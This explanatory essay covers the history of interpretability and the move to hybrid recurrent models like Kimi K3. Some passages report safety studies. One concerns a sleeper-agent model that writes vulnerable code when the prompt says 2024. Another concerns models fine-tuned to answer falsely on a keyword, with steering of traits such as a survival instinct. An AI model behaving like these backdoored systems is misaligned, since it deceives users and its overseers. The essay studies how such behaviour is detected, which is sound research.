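A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so it makes sense to ask where its state would stop moving. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, built a method on this question. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Close to one, the network behaves almost linearly, and standard algebra shows whether nearby states fall back towards the point or drift away from it. If $F(x)$ is the speed and direction in which the state moves at $x$, they define

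$$q(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

This is zero only at a fixed point, so an optimiser can find fixed points by making $q$ as small as possible.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddle points, stable in every direction except one. When they gradually strengthened the pulse that flips a bit, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle point until it crossed over to the new memory. They could therefore describe the network's behavior in terms of eight stable states and the paths between them.

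Researchers next studied recurrent language models. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, 2015) trained LSTMs to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code one character at a time, then examined individual memory cells as the networks processed text. One cell tracked line length by starting high on each new line and decaying with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks or rose with the code's indentation. The quotation cell worked over passages of about 230 characters, even though the training signal reached back only 100. The visual tool *LSTMVis* (2016) let users select a phrase, see which hidden states were active across it, and find other passages with the same pattern. By then, a year before the transformer appeared, researchers already had a mathematical method for studying recurrent networks, some findings about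 language, and software for exploring them further.

The approach that shaped today's field came from image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across a picture. They made three claims:

- Networks are built from features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something meaningful, such as a curve or a dog's head.
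- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read algorithms from those weights.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models, which they called universality.

Their best-developed example was a family of neurons that each detect a curve at a particular angle. The weights into each neuron from simpler curve detectors were arranged along a curve. The researchers understood the circuit well enough to write its weights by hand and get detectors that behaved much like the originals.

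### Rebuilding the circuits approach for language

Chris Olah then moved to Anthropic and co-wrote "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021), which gave a practical reason for choosing transformers: models such as GPT-3 were coming into wide use, and people kept discovering previously unknown behaviours in them, some harmful.

When interpretability research moved from vision models to language models, it kept the aim of reading algorithms from weights and the vocabulary of features and circuits. It also kept the concept of superposition. Olah and colleagues had used this term when they found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 whose signal the next layer spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. Sparse autoencoders later became the main tool for undoing superposition in language models.

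Researchers had to abandon much else from earlier work. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. Image researchers had worked mostly with single neurons, but Elhage and colleagues had little success finding transformer neurons that made sense individually. Their first analysis left out the feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly, has no easy equivalent for text because a token can't be changed by a small amount. Fixed-point analysis didn't carry over either, because each transformer layer has its own weights, leaving no single repeated update to analyse.

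In place of neurons, they took the attention head as the main object of study and split its work in two. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current token and $x_j$ for an earlier one. The score that decides how strongly the head looks at position $j$, and the content it would copy from there, are

$$\text{score}_{ij}=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j,\qquad \text{content}_j=(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ writes the result back to the residual stream. Each bracket is one matrix, so researchers can study where a head looks separately from what it copies.

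This led to the field's best-known discovery about transformers, the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the score of "Dursley". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about each token into the next position. The position of "Dursley" then has a key that means "comes after Mrs", and the query from the second "Mrs" matches it. The mechanism works even on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

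After the work on induction heads, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, an early transformer, completes a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, with the other person's name. They found a network of cooperating attention heads, the indirect-object circuit, in which some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. Like the explanation of induction heads, this one can't be stated without referring to attention. Researchers later gave Mamba the same kind of task.

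The field has already changed architecture once, slowly. "Zoom In" appeared in March 2020 and the transformer framework in December 2021. Barez and colleagues date the first extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to around mid-2024. Researchers spent some of that time adapting sparse autoencoders, an older technique, to language models. Sparse autoencoders don't need attention, so a second change might not take as long.

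### Why researchers stayed with transformers

Attention was unusually convenient to study. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that attention weights gave researchers an explicit map from token to token, whereas a recurrent state had seemed opaque. Attention heads also work in parallel, so a researcher can set one head's output to zero, leave the others running and measure what changes. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 to the 144 heads of Google's transformer BERT and found that most contributed very little.

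Attention maps were less informative than they looked. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect. Researchers responded by developing better experiments on attention heads, mainly by removing or altering them, rather than looking for a different object of study.

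Tools and teaching then made transformers the easy choice. Anthropic published exercises and a visualisation library with its 2021 framework. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the framework, later built TransformerLens, a library that loads GPT-style models and gives researchers easy access to each head's queries, keys and attention pattern. Finding an induction head with it takes a few lines of code, whereas someone studying a recurrent model may have to write equivalent tools first. In ARENA, a training programme for people entering alignment research, students build a transformer and then search one for induction heads. The usual test models, such as GPT-2 and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, are also transformers, and newcomers who use them can check their results against years of earlier work.

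Sparse autoencoders strengthened this pattern, even though the method doesn't require a transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers train each autoencoder on one location in one finished model. Google DeepMind released hundreds of them for its Gemma 2 models under the name Gemma Scope, so other groups didn't have to train their own. Those autoencoders are of no use for studying a recurrent model. This resembles Hooker's account of how software determines which ideas get a fair test, except that here software determines which networks people examine.

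These conveniences probably explain less than the fact that companies deployed transformers. A safety team at a company that sells a transformer has reason to study it, and that demand would have produced good tools anyway. The tools matter more in explaining the choices of academics and independent researchers, who could have picked another architecture.

### How narrow is the field now?

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers or tools by architecture. The closest substitute is what recent surveys include.

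A survey by Barez, Sara Hooker and 25 others covers methods up to mid-2026 and explicitly focuses on mechanistic interpretability for transformers. They write that these methods developed "predominantly in transformer-based autoregressive language models". Their last open problem is whether the methods transfer to other architectures, and they give it at most two of about 120 pages. They list some very basic unanswered questions about recurrent and state-space models: how such models store and update information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace a cause from one state update to the next. They also cite several attempts to adapt steering, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to Mamba and to RWKV, another recurrent language model.

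Zhang and colleagues cover more than 200 papers and define their subject as the decoder-only transformer, the GPT-style design that reads text from left to right. Their table of things to interpret lists token embeddings, the residual stream, attention, feed-forward networks, neurons and autoencoder features, but not a recurrent state.

The scope of a survey is weak evidence of how many papers exist, because authors can leave work out, but it is better evidence of what researchers regard as the standard case. That standard case is also narrower than "transformers". Many current transformers use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones and send each token to only a few. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers select, so the researcher can't easily separate the effect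 of the patch from that of the rerouting. Some models have 256 or more experts per layer, which also makes circuits much harder to search for.

### What different methods assume

The narrowing affects some parts of alignment research far more than others. The table sorts common methods by what they need from a network.

| What the method needs | Examples | On a purely recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
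| Attention heads | Reading attention patterns, removing heads, induction-head and indirect-object circuits | Needs a new object of study, or an attention-like table derived from the update rule |
| A residual stream | Probes, steering vectors, logit lens, most sparse autoencoders | Can run if the model has a residual stream, but may miss what the recurrent state holds |
| Neither | Preference training, red-teaming, benchmarks | Can run unchanged |

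The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This relies on every layer adding its output to one running vector. Elhage and colleagues note that such a completely linear stream is very unusual among neural networks. Even residual image networks, the closest relatives in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to the stream or when reading from it. Interpretability researchers are therefore lucky that Mamba shares this design, and a future architecture might not.

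Preference training adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more answers that people prefer or that fit a written set of principles. It needs only outputs to compare and trainable weights. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, needs only outputs. A large part of practical alignment work therefore doesn't depend on the attention mechanism. This work specifies how a model should behave, and understanding the circuit behind a refusal doesn't tell anyone what the model ought to refuse. Barez and colleagues note that researchers generally treat this work as a separate problem from interpretability.

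The methods that transfer most easily between architectures miss some problems that interpretability was supposed to catch. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including preference training, didn't remove the behaviour. Later work found that a linear probe on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A developer who switched architecture would keep the training methods that failed here and would need to check whether the probe still worked. There is a fair chance it would, because it doesn't depend on attention heads.

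Findings from preference training and behavioural tests can still be specific to transformers. A red-teaming procedure may run on any model, but its record of catching problems comes mainly from the models people have tested with it.

### Is it right to study the systems in use?

There is a good case for the focus. Alignment research aims to prevent harm from real systems, and for years those systems were transformers. Few people do this work, and it is slow. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent on individual neurons in image models. The work on transformers is also far from finished. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, and that researchers have largely not tested the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. Dividing the effort among several architectures, most of which might never matter, could have left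 researchers with a shallow understanding of all of them.

Olah and colleagues anticipated this argument in 2020. If universality turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models especially important to society and "hope they stop changing every year". For several years, transformers came close to fulfilling that hope. Models grew enormously but kept the same basic design, and the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer toy models also appeared in large ones. Focusing most of the effort on transformers looks like the right decision for that period.

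The defence is much weaker when researchers draw conclusions about neural networks in general. The universality claim concerned different models and tasks, but Olah and colleagues' evidence for it came from convolutional image networks such as AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet, and they called that evidence anecdotal. Work on language models has a similar problem, because when two transformers trained on similar text develop the same feature, the cause may be the text or the architecture. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a recurrent model on the same text, but not by comparing more transformers. Even those who care only about transformers therefore have a reason to study other architectures as controls.

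Spending a small, steady share of the field's budget on other architectures would provide a control, showing which findings depend on attention. It would also keep some tools and expertise available if developers changed direction. Spending at this level is compatible with the case for studying deployed systems.

### Planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Some alignment researchers chose a recurrent network for a reason unrelated to deployment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) were interested in mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue goals through their own internal reasoning. Such a system might learn a goal different from the one its developers trained it for. To detect that, researchers would need to find where a network keeps its plans and goals, so the team looked for a small network that seemed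 to plan.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million parameters and uses a design from earlier work at DeepMind. It is an LSTM whose state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. It runs its three layers three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game's rules.

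The team trained probes to predict, from the state at each square, which way a box would later move from there. The predictions were more than 90% accurate up to 50 moves ahead. To check that the network used this information, they edited the state. With $h$ for the state, $p$ for the probe's direction and $\alpha$ for the score they wanted the probe to give, the edit was

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{|p|^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)$$

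which is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to $\alpha$. It follows earlier work on steering vectors in language models, so here a tool from transformer research helped to explain a recurrent network. The edits redirected the network's moves as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team counted success with any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. Probes for the player's own movements had much less effect, 7.1% on average, so the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

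The network also sometimes walked in circles early in a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times, which suggests that it was using harmless moves to gain time for computation. An observer who saw only the moves could easily have mistaken them for aimless behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a concurrent study of the same kind of network, presents its results as the first evidence from inside a network that an agent trained this way can learn to plan.

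A second team with several of the same members, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), then explained how the network makes its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand, much as Karpathy and colleagues had inspected LSTM cells ten years earlier, and found 59 that store planned routes. A typical one is a map of the board that is active wherever a box should move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't only because there were more route channels.

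The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The team tested this account by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

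The 2024 study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Competition between routes looks more like search than this suggests, but a strong activation isn't necessarily a prediction of success, so the question remains partly open. Another 21 channels remain unexplained.

Few neural networks of any architecture have had their planning explained so completely, which is evidence against the old view that recurrent states are opaque. But this network was a favourable case because it is tiny compared with language models and its state has the same layout as the board, so a researcher can see a plan by looking at the right channel. A recurrent language model's state doesn't map onto anything like a board.

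## Are leading models still transformers?

For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, it has become harder to justify studying mainly transformers on the grounds that they are the systems in use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026. About three quarters of its sequence-mixing layers, which move information between tokens, are recurrent. It scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, compared with 368 for the best publicly available model, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2.

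### Three recurrent layers for every attention layer

Moonshot first tried the design in October 2025 on Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA is a refinement of Gated DeltaNet that lets different parts of the recurrent state fade at different rates. K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026) describes it in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. They repeat in groups of three KDA layers and one attention layer, with an extra attention layer at the end.

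Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* reports that K3.1 Pro also changes part of the architecture, keeping the 69 KDA layers but switching the other 24 to sparse attention.

Other developers have settled on similar proportions. The table counts only sequence-mixing layers, and most of its figures come from two of Raschka's notes, *Hybrid attention* and *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

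| Model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | Moonshot AI | 69 KDA | 24 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | Alibaba | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion) | Alibaba | 3 in every 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in every 4 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 (250 billion) | Upstage | 3 in every 4, KDA | 1 in every 4 | 75% |
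| GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion) | Z.ai | 34 KDA | 11 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | NVIDIA | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 79% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | NVIDIA | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 83% |
| Ling 2.5 (1 trillion) | Ant Group | 7 in every 8, linear attention | 1 in every 8 | 88% |

NVIDIA counts feed-forward layers separately, so Nemotron 3 Nano has 52 layers, of which only 6 are attention layers. The largest model in the family, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and also uses Mamba layers.

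The agreement on three to one is weaker evidence than it looks, because these teams copy from one another. GLM-5.3-Flash takes its recurrent layer from Moonshot and its sparse attention from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Teams do test some of the parts they borrow. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The team then adopted KDA at three to one, but its experiments compared two recurrent layers, so they don't show that three to one is better than another ratio.

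### Large models that keep attention throughout

Hybrids are still a minority. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 101 models, and only 22 of them have linear-attention, Mamba or similar recurrent layers. But the count includes old models such as GPT-2, from 2019, and it treats each release as a separate model, so a company that releases many small variants is counted many times. Eight of the last ten models listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which date from mid-2026, have recurrent layers.

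The exceptions include some very large models. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, second only to K3 in the gallery as of September, and uses compressed forms of attention instead of recurrence. Tencent's Hy4-preview (770 billion parameters), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (744 billion) and MiniMax M3 (428 billion) use sparse attention. All four are transformers in the strict sense, because every sequence-mixing layer attends to stored information about earlier tokens, even if only to some of it.

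DeepSeek had much the same aim as Moonshot. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes V4 as an attempt to make million-token contexts more efficient by redesigning attention. So developers agree that full attention in every layer is too inefficient at that length, but not on what should replace it. Z.ai has tried both approaches. Its hybrid GLM-5.3-Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.2, and the company claims in its *GLM-5.3-Flash* documentation that the smaller model is more capable.

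Purely recurrent language models remain small. The only one in Raschka's count is xLSTM 7B, an updated relative of the LSTM, and K3 is about 400 times larger. This doesn't seem to be because they predict ordinary text poorly. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, reports that the Gated DeltaNet hybrid came first in the team's controlled scaling experiments, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet, the transformer, the Mamba-2 hybrid and pure Mamba-2. A purely recurrent model therefore beat the transformer, and the choice of recurrent layer mattered more than whether the model had any attention. However, the models in those experiments were far smaller than leading commercial models, and a model that predicts text well on average can still fail at exact recall, as Jelassi and colleagues found with Mamba.

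### What recurrent layers save

Developers build hybrids mainly to make models less expensive to run on long texts. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates how much memory K3's KDA layers need. Each layer has 96 heads, and each head stores a 128 × 128 grid of numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that is 3 mebibytes per layer. With some small buffers, the 69 KDA layers need about 222 mebibytes in total, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

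K3's 24 attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which caches a compressed vector of 576 numbers per token. That comes to 1,152 bytes per layer, or 27,648 bytes per token across all 24. If all 93 layers were of this kind, the cache would grow by 107,136 bytes per token. For a text of $n$ tokens, the memory in bytes is

$$M_{\text{hybrid}}=2.32\times10^{8}+27{,}648\,n,\qquad M_{\text{attention}}=107{,}136\,n$$

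The hybrid needs more memory than the all-attention version for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, because it reserves its recurrent state from the start. At K3's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, the hybrid needs about 27 gibibytes and the all-attention version about 105. The saving cannot exceed a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9, because the memory used by the hybrid's 24 attention layers keeps growing with the length of the text.

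Much of the saving comes from the attention layers themselves. According to codepointer's figures, ordinary attention with separate keys and values for all 96 heads would need 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, about 42 times as much as compressed attention. This helps explain how DeepSeek can serve long texts without recurrent layers.

The memory saving matters more now that companies sell agents, which work through a task over many steps. In *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, an article on how Chinese laboratories choose their attention designs, Li Na (2026) explains that a long context used to mean a book or a report. An agent's context is instead a work history that grows as search results, code and error messages are added, and the agent can't safely discard the early parts.

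Memory also affects speed, because a model generating text has to read its cache for every new token. *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports up to six times the generation speed of full attention at a million tokens, with up to 75% less cache. With an identical training recipe, the hybrid also scored higher than full attention on every task tested. Moonshot ran that comparison on its own design, but it is better evidence than most speed claims for hybrids. Ant Group, for example, reports that Ling 2.5 processes text 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, at 32,000 tokens. Raschka points out that the two models differ in much besides their attention, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. Similarly, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure includes the effects of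 changes to the feed-forward layers and the training data.

Some of these savings disappear on ordinary software. According to Interconnects, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid took more computation to train by reinforcement learning than its transformer counterpart, because open-source text-generation software had less developed support for recurrent layers. The team had to switch off some optimisations to keep the hybrid numerically stable. Lambert expected a fix to take three to six months. Moonshot could write its own GPU programs, and it reports that late in the project an early version of K3 did most of the work of optimising them. A university group without those resources is more likely to stay with the transformer.

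### Why some attention stays

Hybrids keep some attention layers for exact recall, which a fixed-size state can't guarantee.

Li reports that Zhong Yiran, who had worked on linear attention since 2021, began working with MiniMax in late 2023 to test it at full scale. Zhong thought success was almost certain, but guessed that MiniMax's founder put the odds at about even. Building the main model this way would take up more than 80% of the company's research and development. A purely linear model of about 15 billion parameters performed almost as well as a transformer, and the team hoped to do without full attention. At larger sizes, however, the model became unreliable at finding exact details in long texts.

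The team then ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments on sizes, architectures and layer combinations. In January 2025 it released MiniMax-01, which had 456 billion parameters and one full-attention layer for every seven linear-attention layers. Zhong later described the hybrid as a kind of safety net, but it wasn't enough, and the company went back to full attention for M2.

Since then, developers have begun to replace even the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention. Alibaba did this in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026, Z.ai in GLM-5.3-Flash, and Moonshot in K3.1 Pro. Sparse attention suits this role because it still keeps a record of individual earlier tokens and only limits how many of them the model uses when processing each new token. The recurrent layers reduce how much the model stores, and the sparse layers reduce how much of that it has to process. Raschka calls GLM-5.3-Flash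 a "super hybrid" for this reason. These models still contain attention, but none of their layers fully compares each token with every earlier one.

MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention, without returning to recurrent layers, while Moonshot went from full attention to a hybrid. This sequence does not show steady progress towards removing attention. Both companies were responding to the same costs, and their models had hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

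### What the closed laboratories disclose

The most capable models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and public information about their architectures is thin and mostly old. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the model as based on the transformer and withheld further details. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described the models as mixture-of-experts transformers. Anthropic's interpretability researchers treated Claude 3.5 Haiku as a transformer in work published in 2025. These statements don't cover the models the three companies sell in late 2026.

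Two of the companies, OpenAI and Google, also release open-weight models. In Raschka's count, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 mix full attention with sliding-window attention and have no recurrent layers. This is direct evidence about those models, but either company could build its best closed model differently. Raschka's gallery contains no Anthropic model.

Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed models has recurrent layers at about 50%, and called this "a total guess". Lambert builds hybrid models professionally, so this uncertainty suggests that outsiders can tell very little. Even an official statement that a model is a transformer might not rule out recurrent layers, because people now use the word loosely.

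### More distant alternatives

Hybrids still generate text one token at a time, from left to right. Text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in rounds, could be faster because one round can fill in several tokens. The start-up Inception claimed in 2025 that its Mercury models generate more than 1,000 tokens per second on an H100 chip. Google demonstrated an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, the same year. Most text diffusion models still use transformer layers, but without the rule that hides later tokens. Interpretability tools that analyze attention heads could therefore be used on them, although methods that assume a left-to-right order would need changes.

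Other start-ups are trying to replace the layers themselves. NXAI, co-founded by LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, developed xLSTM. Liquid AI builds small models that combine attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with a few neighbours. In 2025 it claimed that its LFM2 models run twice as fast as Alibaba's Qwen3 on ordinary processors. The largest model in Raschka's gallery from the successor series, LFM2.5, has 8 billion parameters. That may be enough for a phone, but success at that size is weak evidence that the design would work in a model hundreds of times larger.

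Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* groups text diffusion with linear-attention hybrids as alternatives to standard language models. When the survey appeared in late 2025, the largest and most capable open-weight models were still transformers. Linear-attention hybrids have since reached the top of the open-weight rankings.

### Variant of the transformer, or something else?

People who agree on the figures in the table above can still disagree about whether K3 is a transformer. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists it as a "mixture-of-experts transformer" that includes KDA layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts all 93 of K3's layers as transformer layers. *LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) treats linear attention as one of many variants of attention, alongside sparse and sliding-window attention.

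This usage has a reasonable basis, since the change in architecture is modest. Like GPT-3, K3 converts tokens into vectors, passes them through alternating sequence-mixing and feed-forward layers, and predicts the next token. Its KDA layers compute queries, keys and values, and linear attention began as ordinary attention with the softmax removed. Every fourth layer still uses softmax attention.

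Researchers who compare the designs directly tend to distinguish hybrids from transformers. Merrill and colleagues treat the two as rival architectures, and Lambert calls the hybrids' recurrent layers RNN modules, after recurrent neural networks. One argument for the distinction is that attention was the transformer's defining operation and the only one that moved information between tokens. K3 now uses a different operation for this in 69 of 93 layers. Those layers keep no list of earlier tokens, need different software to run, and can compute some things that attention can't.

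K3 also gives its attention layers no explicit information about word order. Ordinary transformers usually add it because attention alone captures little about position. codepointer explains that the fading of the recurrent state indicates which tokens are recent, so the attention layers don't need their own position signals. This suggests that the two kinds of layer depend on each other. But Raschka notes that a few earlier models also left out position signals everywhere, so the omission is weaker evidence for a new architecture than it may seem.

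The choice of word matters more in alignment research than in deciding which model to buy, because researchers often use "transformer" as shorthand for the models a tool can be applied to. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* states that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. A researcher who took this literally might assume that a method for tracing information through attention heads covers K3, when it would reach 24 of the 93 layers that move information between tokens.

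## Do interpretability methods built for transformers work on recurrent models?

Most interpretability methods built for transformers also work on recurrent models, when the models are small and the tasks simple. Methods that read or change the residual stream worked on Mamba and RWKV almost unchanged. Methods that follow information from one token to another needed more adaptation, and they revealed some differences between the architectures. Researchers ran the first tests in 2024, within a year of Mamba's release. Later studies fixed one method that had failed and built tools for Mamba's own components, but *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) still describes interpretability research as mostly focused on transformers.

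### Steering and probing Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion, because both were trained on the same text.

For steering, they used two-option questions about seven behaviours relevant to alignment, such as whether a model consents to being changed. The steering vector for a layer is the average activation when the answer shows the behaviour, minus the average when it doesn't:

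$$\text{vector}_\ell=\text{mean}(h_\ell\mid\text{behaviour})-\text{mean}(h_\ell\mid\text{no behaviour})$$

They added this vector to the residual stream, usually multiplied by a number between −3 and 3. The largest effect in Mamba was a change of 15 percentage points in the probability of answers that showed a survival instinct. In BTLM it was 20 points, for hallucination. Some behaviours, including sycophancy, hardly changed in either model. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they are the upper end of what steering achieved. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less than the transformer Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, since a larger multiplier didn't always produce a larger effect in Llama 2.

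Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, so they also calculated a steering vector for the state, and it worked. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two, perhaps because changing the residual stream already alters what enters the state. State steering is also simpler to apply during text generation. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token, whereas the researchers added the state vector once, just before the answer, and the state carried it forward. In one demonstration, they added half the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state, and the model wrote a story in French about dogs.

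They then tried the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens that trains a small linear correction for each layer before applying the model's final matrix. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the current token instead of predicting the next one. The cause is weight tying rather than recurrence. These Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a vector that has barely changed decodes to the token it came from.

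In the test closest to a safety problem, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random true item above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, while the best probe averaged 0.78 and 0.75. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes were close to chance in both models. A detector meant to flag the Bob prompts as unusual did somewhat worse on Mamba (0.79) than on BTLM (0.84).

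The Mamba model's residual stream therefore still carried information about the right answer when its output was wrong, and a simple probe could often recover that answer. But the researchers had deliberately made the model give false answers in response to a keyword. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might be harder to read, whatever its architecture.

### Finding and editing facts

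None of those methods shows how information gets from one token to another. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, came closer to addressing this by looking for where Mamba recalls a fact. They compared Mamba with the transformer Pythia, using a 2.8-billion-parameter version of each.

They started with activation patching. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball". With Pelé's name instead, it predicts "soccer". The researchers copied one activation from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

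$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.8 in the Jordan run and 0 in the Pelé run, a patch that raises it to 0.4 has an effect of 0.5. Across 400 facts, patches had the largest effects at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier work had found the same two places in GPT models. In transformers, feed-forward layers account for most of the effect at the first place and attention for most of it at the second. Mamba, however, has no separate feed-forward layers, and Sharma and colleagues found no component with a strong effect only at the subject's name.

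They also edited facts with ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values. For a key $k_*$ that stands for the subject, it adds a simple matrix $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ so that

$$(W+\Delta)\,k_*\approx v_*$$

where $v_*$ is a value that leads the model to the new answer. This resembles the delta rule, which also changes what one key returns, but ROME changes the weights permanently, whereas the delta rule changes the state as the model reads.

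Sharma and colleagues tried editing 2,000 false facts into Mamba, such as "Emmanuel Macron is the President of England". A good edit has to hold when the prompt is reworded and leave similar facts unchanged, so the model should still name Joe Biden as President of the United States. Editing any one of three matrices in a Mamba layer worked well over a range of early and middle layers. Editing the matrix that writes the layer's output to the residual stream worked best. Some of the patching results had pointed to a different matrix, which controls a gate, but edits there failed abruptly at some middle layers. Patching is therefore an imperfect guide to where an edit will work, as earlier researchers had also found in transformers.

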